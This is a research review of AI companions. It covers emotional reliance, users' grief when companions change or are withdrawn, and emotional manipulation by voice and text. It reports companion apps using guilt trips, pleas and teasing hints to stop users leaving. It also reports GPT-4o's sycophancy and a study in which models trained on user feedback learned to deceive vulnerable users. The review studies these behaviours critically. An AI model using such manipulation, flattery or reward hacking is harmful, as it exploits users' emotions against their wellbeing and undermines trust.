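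xAI does not appear to have published any test of emotional reliance on these companions. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, but has published safety results for later models. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists tests of self-harm refusals and sycophancy, but none of emotional reliance. That omission is less surprising than it might seem, because Grok 4.6 mainly produces text and was not yet available in xAI's consumer apps. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation, but as a dangerous capability alongside weapons and hacking, which is a different concern from users becoming attached to the model.

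Sycophancy may be the closest measure to reliance. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* reports that Grok 4.1, a model for xAI's consumer apps, scored 0.19 or 0.23 for sycophancy, depending on the version, compared with 0.07 for its predecessor (lower is better). The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that xAI was at the same time promoting the model's high marks for emotional intelligence, including a more empathetic answer to someone who missed their cat. Kirk and colleagues also found more sycophancy when they steered a model to be warmer. But an AI can flatter people without their becoming attached to it, so a sycophancy score is a poor substitute for a test of reliance.

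Outside groups can test some of what xAI has not reported, such as what a companion will say and who can reach it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and found that teenagers could easily reach companions designed for erotic roleplay. But researchers would need xAI's own records to find out how many users return to Ani every night, or how their conversations with her change over several months.

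## Surveys, interviews and reactions to the loss of a companion

Usage records can show that someone talks to a companion every night, but researchers have to ask what that person gets out of it and what they would miss without it. The answers are good evidence of what a bond with an AI can be like. They don't reliably show how common such bonds are, because most respondents are volunteers who already have a companion.

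### Imagining a companion in the room

Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026), in *If I Can See You*, asked 17 people with close AI companions how the relationship would change if the companion had a visible body in their surroundings. Twelve called the companion a close friend and five a romantic partner, and ten had used companions for more than a year. For three weeks, the participants kept a diary, often with photographs, of places where they talked to the companion or would have liked to. The researchers used AI to add a companion to some of the photographs, as it might appear through mixed-reality glasses, which overlay computer graphics on the wearer's view. They then interviewed each participant about the pictures.

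None of the participants wore such glasses, so the study records what people expect of a body, and those expectations could be wrong. But they were thinking about a companion they knew well, in their own kitchen or car, which is more concrete than the usual question about a hypothetical robot.

Sixteen of the 17 participants expected a body to make the companion feel more present. One man, looking at the picture of his bedroom, described "just having a sense of a presence somebody around". A non-human body could also give comfort, and one woman wanted a blue ball of flame in her car that pulsed as it talked. Several also thought gestures and facial expressions would make the companion easier to understand, since it could point at what it was discussing.

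Many participants thought a companion's body could also be a nuisance. A man who liked the idea of company in public wanted only a voice while he was cooking, because a moving figure might distract him and make him burn the dinner. One woman was happy to text her companion from the bath but "would never want" a three-dimensional one near her there. She also wanted to hear its footsteps, because she imagined it creeping up on her. A figure that other people could see would also make a private relationship public. Users would have to decide who could see it and how it should look and behave in company, and some might be judged for having it.

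Some participants thought a body would leave less to the imagination. "With voice only, I get to imagine its look," said one man, who found that freedom more personal and playful. Another participant pointed out that a virtual body might have only a few stock movements, such as waving or spinning, whereas a voice can describe anything. These comments fit the theory about limits on imagination, but the theory also predicts a weaker bond, and participants generally expected to feel closer to a visible companion. The man who enjoyed imagining his companion's looks also said that a body would make it more vivid and convincing. Chen, Zhan and Jin conclude that a body could increase emotional dependence too.

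### How users describe an existing bond

A companion can have a body that exists only in words. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a 44-year-old American, called Vera in the article, who fell in love with Theodore, a customised version of Claude. Theodore describes itself as having a strong jaw and brown eyes that turn amber in some lights. Vera told Tait that she had not been looking for a companion.

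In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from Asia, Europe and North America about the beginning, intimate period and end of their relationships with AI partners. Participants felt that their partners had a will of their own, and some partners had encouraged them to reveal personal details. Participants revealed more as they grew closer, although some worried that other people might see the conversations. UPV (2026), the Valencian university involved in the research, reports that some relationships included simulated weddings and pregnancies, and that some ended in something like a break-up. The platforms offered different combinations of text, images and voice, but the interviews were mainly about privacy and did not compare these combinations.

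During recruitment for this study, some people asked their AI partner whether they should take part, and several then declined. The sample may therefore lack the people who defer most to a companion.

Interviews with a larger group led to a questionnaire, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory or HAABI. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, first spoke to 52 Chinese users aged 18 to 35, of whom 45 were women and 35 considered the AI a romantic partner. They turned the themes of the interviews into questionnaire items, gave these to 673 users and looked for groups of items that people tended to answer alike. Twenty items survived, in four groups:

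- Emotional realism is the feeling that the AI's care is genuine, which people can have while knowing that it is a program.
- Separation anxiety is distress at losing access to it.
- Emotional investment is the feeling and effort that the user puts into the bond.
- Romantic intimacy covers romantic and private interactions.

Thirty-three of the 52 interviewees talked about distress when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory. Only five mentioned guilt, for example at neglecting it, and only four had cared for it, for example by comforting it when it seemed low. This gives some support to De Freitas's idea that an AI can trigger caregiving, but suggests that comfort and fear of loss are more common. However, the interviewers asked directly how people would feel if their chat history vanished, which would have brought out fear of loss more readily than guilt. They had also selected people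 for their emotional use of AI, so the proportions can't be generalized to all users.

The HAABI measures separation distress better than the single question about sadness in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but it was not designed to measure the effect of a voice or a body. Chen, Xue and colleagues pooled users of text, voice and mixed interfaces and mostly left out robots, so two people with the same score may have had very different companions.

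### A year with a companion chatbot

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, mentors or romantic partners. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. The researchers measured how far the chatbot had become part of users' daily lives, how much users turned to it for companionship and how much they confided in it. The study did not measure the use of voice.

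People who used the chatbot intensively at first tended to be doing so a year later, and heavier use at that point went with lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that chatbots displace human company. In the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of time with others went with well-being about 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

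−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

After this calculation, a link of −0.06 remained, which was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced human contact mainly explained the link, but by their own estimates it accounts for about 0.02 of a total of 0.08, or roughly a quarter. The lack of significance doesn't show that the remainder is zero. Both parts are also very small.

The second survey measured use, human contact and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which came first. If a user's closest friend moved abroad between the surveys, she might see fewer people, feel worse and chat more with Character.AI. The data would look the same as if using the chatbot had led her to see less of her friends. Adjusting for how she felt a year earlier would not help, because the friend hadn't left yet. In addition, nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take the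 second survey.

Lonelier people do seem to use companions more. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on a wellness app's website, summarises a different 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use later. If each increases the other, attributing the whole association in a survey to the chatbot will exaggerate the harm.

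An experiment can test whether AI use affects loneliness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, saw more people in person and spent more time with them. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they had gone back to using AI.

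This is much stronger evidence that AI can displace human contact, but the participants were not typical companion users. Most of them (84.4%) used AI most often for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. AI can therefore displace human contact even when users aren't attached to it, and presumably even when it has no warm voice. Someone who relies on a companion for comfort could react differently to losing it for two weeks. Participants also knew they were taking a long break from AI, and may have made a point of seeing friends because of it.

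### Where users report benefits

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used text-based AI for social purposes. They sorted the respondents into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who had an intimate bond with it. The closer the respondents' bond, the more fully their need to feel cared for and connected was met, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups.

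The first finding partly reflects overlap between the measures, because people who say they feel close to an AI will also tend to say that it gives them closeness. Loneliness questionnaires cover people's lives in general, so the weak result for loneliness is more informative. It fits the trials, in which companions often provided relief at the time but had little lasting effect.

Some people formed deep companionships with an AI through text, without believing that it had feelings, so neither an audible voice nor that belief is required. Practical motives and companionship often went together.

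Student users of Replika have described larger benefits. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, mentions a survey in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* adds that those who used it as a friend commonly reported less anxiety, and valued its constant availability and lack of judgement. The survey would have missed students who had already stopped using Replika. The reasons its users gave are mostly about how it treated them, as attachment theory would predict. But they were never asked to compare it with a version without a face, so they may not know what its avatar contributed.

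### When a companion's personality changes

Companies sometimes change a companion for all its users on the same day. Researchers can treat such an update as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that partly substitutes for random assignment, because users receive it whether or not they are lonely. De Freitas and his colleagues used two such updates in a study that Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after.

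| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2023 | August 2025 |
| Change | Erotic role-play removed | GPT-5 introduced, with a colder and less flattering manner |
| Warning | Abrupt | Advertised in advance |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Loss-related posts that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

These are percentages of posts, and the people posting may have changed. Suppose a forum normally receives 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative. If an update prompts 400 extra complaints and changes nothing else, 530 of the 1,400 posts are negative, or 38%. A rise as steep as Replika's could come from a few hundred angry users while everyone else felt much as before. De Freitas also points out that terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope" are not diagnoses.

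Unlike complaints about a redesigned email program, many of these complaints described losing someone. Users said the chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Hamada and Gu note that the research included 1,452 participants in seven surveys, and that talk of loss and demands for the old version increased after the updates. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, negative posts about Replika stayed more common for close to a month, and users who felt that its identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. This last finding is a correlation, and people who were already struggling might have been quicker to feel that Replika had changed identity.

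The reaction was stronger among Replika users. Boles connects this with the app's focus on intimate relationships, but it could equally come from the lack of warning, or from the removal of sex in particular, which some subscribers experienced as a rejection. The Debrief reports on written accounts from 29 users of Replika's romantic mode, some of whom had emotional breakdowns when the app's behaviour suddenly changed.

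When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users mostly missed its manner. One wrote, in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that it had "this warmth and understanding that felt... human". OpenAI promised within days to bring the model back. Fortune (2026) reported that when the company retired it in early 2026, some users tried to recreate it on their own computers.

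Part of the anger was about having no choice. The Decoder describes a small study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, in which posts that stressed coercion more strongly were also more likely to demand rights. The share of posts expressing grief stayed between about 13% and 17%, regardless of how strongly they complained of coercion. Grief and resentment therefore seem to have been separate reactions.

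Neither update tests the effect of a voice. GPT-5 changed what ChatGPT wrote and how warmly it wrote it, and the Replika update changed what the companion was willing to do. Replika's avatars stayed on screen while users said the companion had gone, so a familiar face was evidently not enough to preserve its identity. This favours the view that people bond mainly with how a system treats them, but they might still mind a new face or voice even if the behaviour stayed the same.

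### When a voice or a body is lost

In the ideal natural experiment, a companion's voice would change overnight while its words and memory stayed the same. No published study seems to have examined such a change.

姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"), reports that at least two major platforms in China withdrew user-made companions on 15 July 2026, the day new national rules on humanlike AI took effect. Users had been able to choose a companion's personality, voice, way of speaking and relationship to them. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, was discussing dinner with her companion, Ai Rui, when she received a system message that Ai Rui had been deleted. A month later she was still reading their old conversations at night until she fell asleep.

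Cheng Yu lost a voice, a personality and a shared history at the same moment, so we can't tell how much of her grief was for each. She told the reporter mostly about times when Ai Rui had been attentive to her. Years of kitchen work had left her hands cracked, and she hid them in gloves. Ai Rui had scolded her for not taking better care of herself and listed steps for treating her hands.

Other users tried to move their companions to programs on their own computers by exporting chat histories of more than a million characters. A graduate student called Xiaojing could not move hers because someone else had created the character. Some refused to try because they believed that a companion would no longer be the same one after the move, even with the same memories. A GPT-4o user quoted by The Decoder similarly said of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

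In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found the same disagreement in online communities. They argue that people's reactions depend on how final they think the loss is, whom they hold responsible and how human they consider the companion. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of their paper on OpenAI's forum, explains that many users distinguish the companion from the company that hosts it. These users can hope to find the companion again on another service. A distinctive voice might make that harder, since the new service would have to reproduce the sound as well as the character, but these studies did not examine voice separately.

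ChatGPT's older voices would have made a better test. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire Standard Voice Mode, then postponed this after users objected. But the words would have changed along with the sound, because the two modes used different models. With Moxie, a talking robot for children, families would lose the voice and character but keep the body. Its maker, Embodied, announced in late 2024 that it was closing and that the robots would stop working because they depended on its servers. There appears to be no systematic research on how the children reacted, which could have shown whether a silent robot was any comfort.

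The best-known case of people mourning a robot involves Sony's robot dog AIBO, which moved, made sounds and responded to its owner but could not hold a conversation. Sony stopped repairing the dogs in 2014, according to *Abrupt Termination* by inbetweenminds, and since January 2015 Buddhist temples in Japan have held memorial services for those beyond repair. Hamada and Gu report that the head priest of Kofukuji, a temple in Chiba Prefecture, commemorated nearly 900 of them over 13 services. A fourteenth service took place at a temple in Matsuyama in December 2025.

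Taking a broken robot dog to a temple instead of replacing it suggests an attachment to that particular dog, one that formed without fluent speech. But the owners had often lived with their dogs for years, so shared history may have mattered as much as the body. Japanese temples also hold services for old dolls and sewing needles, so some owners may have been expressing gratitude and respect for a thing that had served them well, with less grief than the word "funeral" implies. Nobody measured the owners' attachment, before or after the dogs broke down.

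### Whether the grief amounts to attachment

Psychologists don't count missing something as enough to show attachment. Dolan describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and AI software from 2010 to 2025. They looked for the four signs of attachment (closeness, comfort, a secure base and distress at separation) and for signs of addiction, such as losing control over a habit or continuing it despite harm. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds, but that the studies do not demonstrate either attachment or a distinct addiction.

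Unlike most research on companions, the review by Impram's team treats embodiment as important. It separates physical robots from software because sharing a room with a machine and chatting with an app create different conditions for a bond. This separation makes it harder to use a finding about a care robot as evidence about a chatbot. However, it can't isolate the effect of a body, because the robots and apps also differed in what they could say.

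The review has weaknesses of its own. The records of the original database search no longer exist, so the researchers later rechecked their sources, dropping two and adding one they had overlooked. They say the resulting set is not exhaustive. Two of the 12 studies were preprints.

De Freitas, by contrast, sees all four signs in users of AI companions. Harvard's summary of his argument cites the interviews about daily routines and a study in which Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. The signs thus come from different studies of different people. Finding that some users seek closeness and others grieve does not show that any one person is attached, so the stricter reading seems right on this point.

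The grief reports are good evidence for separation distress. When the companion app Soulmate closed, the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from its users. They knew that the chatbot was not a person, but as she told Scientific American, their attitude was that "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". But people also grieve for a cancelled television series or a retired news anchor, so we can't tell from distress alone whether users had an attachment or a parasocial relationship.

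Cheng Yu's story is stronger evidence than most because she shows three of the four signs of attachment. She opened the app after closing the restaurant at nearly one in the morning, she would have sent Ai Rui a photograph of a cut finger to be comforted, and she grieved when it was gone. The fourth sign, a secure base, is missing. Nothing in the account shows that Ai Rui made her bolder elsewhere, and she had told nobody about the relationship. One journalist's interview can't establish how many users are like her, but it makes it plausible that the 12 studies failed to show attachment partly because of what they measured.

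Grief over losing a companion is not evidence of addiction. A widow can grieve for her husband without having been addicted to him, and a user can mourn a companion that never disrupted her sleep or friendships. To demonstrate addiction, researchers would have to find people who repeatedly tried and failed to cut down while their work or relationships suffered.

Measuring attachment properly has become easier. Chen, Xue and colleagues point to a 2025 questionnaire by Hu and colleagues that covers all four signs of attachment. Researchers could give it to the same users several times, before and after a company changes a voice, and record whether each user types, talks or uses an avatar.

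## Emotional manipulation: what has been tested and what critics argue

People who turn to an AI companion for comfort may also be easier to influence through it. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worry harmless encouragement could gradually build an attachment that leaves users more open to harmful suggestions. The team has only begun to examine this, using court documents and simulated conversations. Some critics object to machines displaying emotion at all.

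### Telling manipulation from warmth and persuasion

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. A workable definition is influencing someone's choice by exploiting an emotion or weakness instead of offering a good reason. Persuasion offers a reason the person can weigh and reject. Ordinary warmth may make people feel better, but it doesn't push them towards a choice.

Suppose a user tells her companion one morning that she is signing off. It could reply in any of these ways:

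- Warmth: "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day."
- Persuasion: "Your job application is due at noon. Do you want to finish it first?"
- Manipulation: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

The deadline is real and matters to the user whether or not the company wants her to stay. The plea works only if she feels responsible for a program that, as far as anyone knows, needs nothing from her.

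Some philosophers say manipulation must be hidden, which would exclude a plea this blatant. The broader definition seems more useful here, because people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it.

A sentence's category can depend on tone. "You're leaving already?" sounds friendly in a bright voice and reproachful in a hurt one. A rule that covered only wording would therefore miss some manipulation by voice.

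Emotional manipulation is harder to judge when it serves a good cause. *Voice and Choice*, a project on virtual health assistants that encourage cancer screening, compares a human voice, a closely matched synthetic voice and a synthetic voice modified to sound more confident and expert. The confidence is justified if the medical advice is sound, but it gives listeners no further reason to attend screening and might make bad advice equally convincing.

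### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Apps that earn money from advertising or subscriptions gain when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what such apps do when a user tries to leave. Users announced that they were leaving in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and did so more often in longer ones. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to give an app a chance to stop them from leaving.

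The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in conversations with six popular companion apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two people judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none in 200 attempts. (The paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but the users were simulated, and including Flourish lowers the overall figure to about 31%.)

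Several of these apps offer fictional characters, so a possessive vampire who refuses to let the user go may be part of the story the user wanted. The audit shows how common such replies are, but it can't establish whether a company designed them or the model learned them from fiction.

To measure the effect on real people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults type to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned lines, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

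| Jessie's reply | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A kind goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| A demand for an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 |

The paper's headline claim that manipulation boosted engagement by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages. Time spent increased only about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half.

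Many of the extra messages came from people who were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. In 42.8% the participant was polite, and one reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, while enjoyment and guilt did not.

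The absence of guilt may count against De Freitas's idea of caregiving capture, in which users stay because they feel they are abandoning someone. So may the finding that the plea was the least effective of the five tactics. However, participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and people who have confided in a companion for a year might react quite differently.

The most effective line was also the most ordinary: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." A friend might say this because they had something to add, but the researchers had supplied Jessie's line in advance, with no particular remark to follow it. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint that there was more to say worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on attachment.

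Customers may not punish companies for using the hint, either. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the replies and asked whether they would consider leaving the app. On a 100-point scale, the arm-grabbing reply scored 73.8 and the plea 70.0, compared with 45.6 for a neutral goodbye. The hint scored 43.0, not reliably different from the goodbye. Market pressure might therefore discourage crude manipulation but not the most effective kind.

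All of these experiments used text, so they did not measure what a hurt voice or a drooping robot head would add. In the live chats, participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to. People who actually need to leave would probably be harder to keep in the chat.

### Emotional appeals for charity

A chatbot's emotional style can change how people feel without clearly changing what they do. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat by text for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Its language was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, which made eight possible personalities. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

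Donations did not differ reliably among the eight personalities (p = 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about 7% of the time). Emotional appeals raised no more than rational ones. People gave slightly more to the pessimistic chatbots, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance and accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations.

The pessimistic chatbots had clearer effects on people's feelings. They lowered participants' mood and seemed less trustworthy and competent. Genç and colleagues warn that gloomy language could exploit negative emotions to make people comply. Their donation figures offer only weak support for this. People gave about €0.97 more for each extra point of trust in the chatbot, but the researchers did not assign trust at random, so the link may exist because generous people are more trusting.

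The experiment compared eight ways of asking, but every group received an appeal, so it can't show whether the chatbot persuaded anyone to give. The researchers also instructed every version to invent realistic data and stories, so it wasn't a clean test of honest persuasion. Some of the personalities were hard to recognise. In a separate check, only 59% of people correctly identified whether the chatbot was authoritative or submissive.

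### Changing the tone of the same words

The strongest evidence about tone comes from a small experiment with synthetic female voices in Mandarin. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the delivery and changed the texts as little as possible. Thirty-six listeners, with an average age of 22.6, used the voices to shop and to get answers to factual questions. They heard neutral, moderate and exaggerated versions of several styles, including emotional, friendly, urgent and authoritative.

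In one task, researchers tried to get listeners to choose a false piece of information from several options. Listeners chose it 27.2% of the time with a neutral voice and 81.8% with a moderately emotional one. An authoritative voice produced a similar rise, from 22.7% to 77.3%, so listeners were not responding only to emotion. If only that option had a distinctive voice, listeners may have chosen it partly because it stood out.

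In the question-answering part of the study, where listeners judged the credibility of reviews, an emotional voice lowered their trust from 4.41 to 3.47 on a seven-point scale. One listener said it made the information seem less objective. When the voice encouraged listeners to buy something, moderate emotion raised their interest from 3.12 to 3.76, but exaggerated emotion made no significant difference. Listeners seem to accept emotion more readily in a sales pitch than in factual information.

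Some of the study's figures sound more dramatic than they are. The largest reported increase, 2,027.6%, is a rise from 2.9% to 61.7% in how often shoppers chose a product recommended by an authoritative voice. The starting rate is equivalent to about one choice in 34, so one or two more such choices at the start would have cut the percentage increase by half or more. The listeners were also young and few. Still, a threefold rise in choosing false answers is large enough to justify repeating the study with more people.

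The experiment also bears on whether manipulation has to be hidden. At the end, listeners correctly identified the emotional voice 83.3% of the time, so they could evidently hear the emotion, but they may not have realised its purpose.

Other evidence suggests that a voice can increase trust even without added emotion. According to *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, people rated a model's information as more accurate when they heard it in a synthetic voice than when they only read it. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, found that people liked and trusted voices more when they resembled their own. They warn that someone could use a brief recording to build a persuasive artificial voice. Users might never notice that such a system had personalised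 its humanlike voice to them.

One risk of emotional manipulation by AI voices is fraud. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) presented 4,100 American adults with recordings or transcripts of scam calls. Of these, 16.5% complied, and up to 36% said they would or might comply when the caller posed as a relative in distress. People were more likely to comply when they found the caller more persuasive. The best synthetic voices were about as persuasive as human ones, so the researchers think the main danger at present is that AI makes such calls cheap. However, survey answers may not predict whether people would send money, and a real call would be more frightening.

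Andriella and colleagues argue that personalised behaviour may be harder to ignore, and may seem more caring, when it comes from a robot in the room. This could make people easier to influence. The argument is plausible, but it rests on studies of robots' presence and persuasiveness that did not test emotional manipulation directly.

### How training can produce manipulation by accident

A company can end up with a manipulative model without intending to. In AI safety, reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines social reward hacking as an AI's use of social and relational cues to gain short-term rewards at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.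 The reward might be a longer conversation, a personal disclosure or a high rating.

Suppose a developer rewards a companion for each message that users send after saying goodbye. Many training methods also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In an idealised version, training changes the odds of a teasing hint relative to a plain goodbye like this:

new odds = old odds × e^((*h* − *g*) / *β*)

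Here *h* is the average reward for the hint, *g* is the average reward for the goodbye, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiment with Jessie, the hint brought 3.60 messages on average and the kind goodbye 0.23. If *β* is 1, the odds of the model giving the hint are multiplied by about 29, so a model that originally gave it in 1% of its replies would now give it in about 23%. If *β* is 5, it would give the hint in only about 2%. The developer in this example rewarded the model only for the number of messages, and nobody told it to exploit curiosity.

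In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded language models for positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly.

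Testers could easily miss this kind of targeting. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none of them. The users in the experiment were simulated in software, so the experiment shows that a model can learn this behavior through training, but not how often commercial products have learned it.

In a milder case that reached the public, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery.

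Kirk and colleagues propose socioaffective alignment as a remedy, which would require an AI system to take account of its own part in forming a user's preferences. Alignment usually means making an AI do what people want, and developers often treat those wants as fixed, but a relationship changes what people want and how they judge it. For example, a user who has spent a year with a companion that always agrees with her may come to dislike disagreement, and would then rate the companion highly for agreeing.

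Kirk and colleagues base this on the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, each of which comes with a dilemma. A companion that always helps a user with difficult emails offers relief now but may leave her less able to write them later. Its advice may help her decide, or it may slowly replace her own judgement. Its company may ease her loneliness, or it may make it easier for her to avoid other people.

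It is difficult to decide who should settle these questions. If the user's approval is unreliable because the AI has shaped it, the developer may be tempted to decide what is good for her, which also threatens her autonomy. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell legitimate changes of preference from undue influence. They suggest ways for users to notice patterns in the relationship that the users themselves would not endorse on reflection.

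The later trial of warm and cold models offers mixed support for their concern. The warm models' appeal faded and sadness at parting grew, which fits the gap the theory describes between short-term approval and later experience, but average health did not suffer.

### Whether displayed feeling is deceptive

Another objection would apply even if no company wanted to keep its users talking. In a 2006 paper on robots in aged care, Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued that robots can't meet older people's social and emotional needs because they can't really care about anyone, so someone who feels loved by a robot is mistaken. The Sparrows held that people want to be cared for, not just to believe they are. On this view, designers who deliberately create this false belief do wrong even if it makes people happier. The Sparrows also expected robots to reduce the human contact that older people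 receive.

An expressive voice makes the objection stronger. If the voice catches on the word "sorry", it suggests that someone is sorry, whereas an apology read in a flat voice could be just a convention, like one printed on a broken ticket machine.

The philosopher John Danaher defended some of these displays in a 2020 paper on robotic deception. He distinguished deception about the outside world, such as a false weather report, from deception about the robot itself. A robot might appear to have a feeling or ability it lacks, or it might hide one it has, for example by turning its head away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

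Danaher thought that hiding an ability was the more serious wrong, a kind of betrayal. He was much less troubled by displays of feeling. He argued that we can't look inside other people either, so we judge their feelings by how they consistently behave, and should judge robots the same way. An obvious reply is that we have further evidence about people, who share our biology. Developers also train language models on human writing, which could explain their sympathetic words even if they feel no sympathy.

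His distinction is still useful for companion apps. If a company tunes a voice to sound hurt so that people stay subscribed, it is displaying a feeling and also hiding its purpose. Even someone who accepts the displayed feeling could reasonably object to the company hiding why it is there.

Defenders also reply that users usually know they are talking to a machine, as Soulmate's users did. However, knowing this doesn't always make people less responsive. Kirk and colleagues recall that Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the chatbot ELIZA for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

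Knowing that a speaker is a machine could lower people's guard. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes research on written fundraising appeals that told a sick girl's story in the first or third person. The researchers suggest that a first-person story from a human fundraiser makes readers suspicious, which dampens their emotions. They think the same story seems more objective when it comes from an AI, so readers feel the intimacy without the suspicion. If so, an "AI" label may be poor protection against an emotional appeal.

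Novels, films and dolls also lead people to care about characters who feel nothing, and hardly anyone calls them fraudulent, which is a good argument against the claim that all displayed emotion is wrong. But an AI companion, unlike a novel, can respond to one person at a particular moment, for example by begging her to stay when she is about to leave, and the company behind it may profit from her response.

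Finally, a machine can comfort people even if its concern for them isn't real. Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested this in a 2017 trial with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. One group spent time with PARO, a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds. A second group had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and a third received their usual care. PARO gave people more pleasure than usual care did. People also looked and talked more with PARO than with the switched-off seal, but PARO had no clear advantage over it in mood or agitation.

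The trial therefore supports the claim that comfort can be real, but suggests that much of it may not require a lifelike display. It doesn't resolve the Sparrows' moral objection, which is strongest for people with dementia because they may not remember that the seal is a machine. A care home might still reasonably use PARO if it calms a frightened resident, as long as it doesn't replace visits from staff and family.

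### Children and isolated users

The defence that users know what they are dealing with is weaker when the users are children. In a 2012 study, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a talking robot controlled by a hidden person. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put Robovie in a closet while it protested that it was scared. Most of the children believed that Robovie had feelings, and most thought it could be a friend. The 15-year-olds believed such things less than the younger children did, but more than half still saw it as a social being with a mind.

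Robots can also sway children's judgement without any emotional appeal. In a 2018 experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, children aged seven to nine compared the lengths of lines. They were right 87% of the time alone and 75% of the time after hearing a group of robots give wrong answers. Of their wrong answers, 74% matched the robots'. Adults in the same experiment did not follow the robots.

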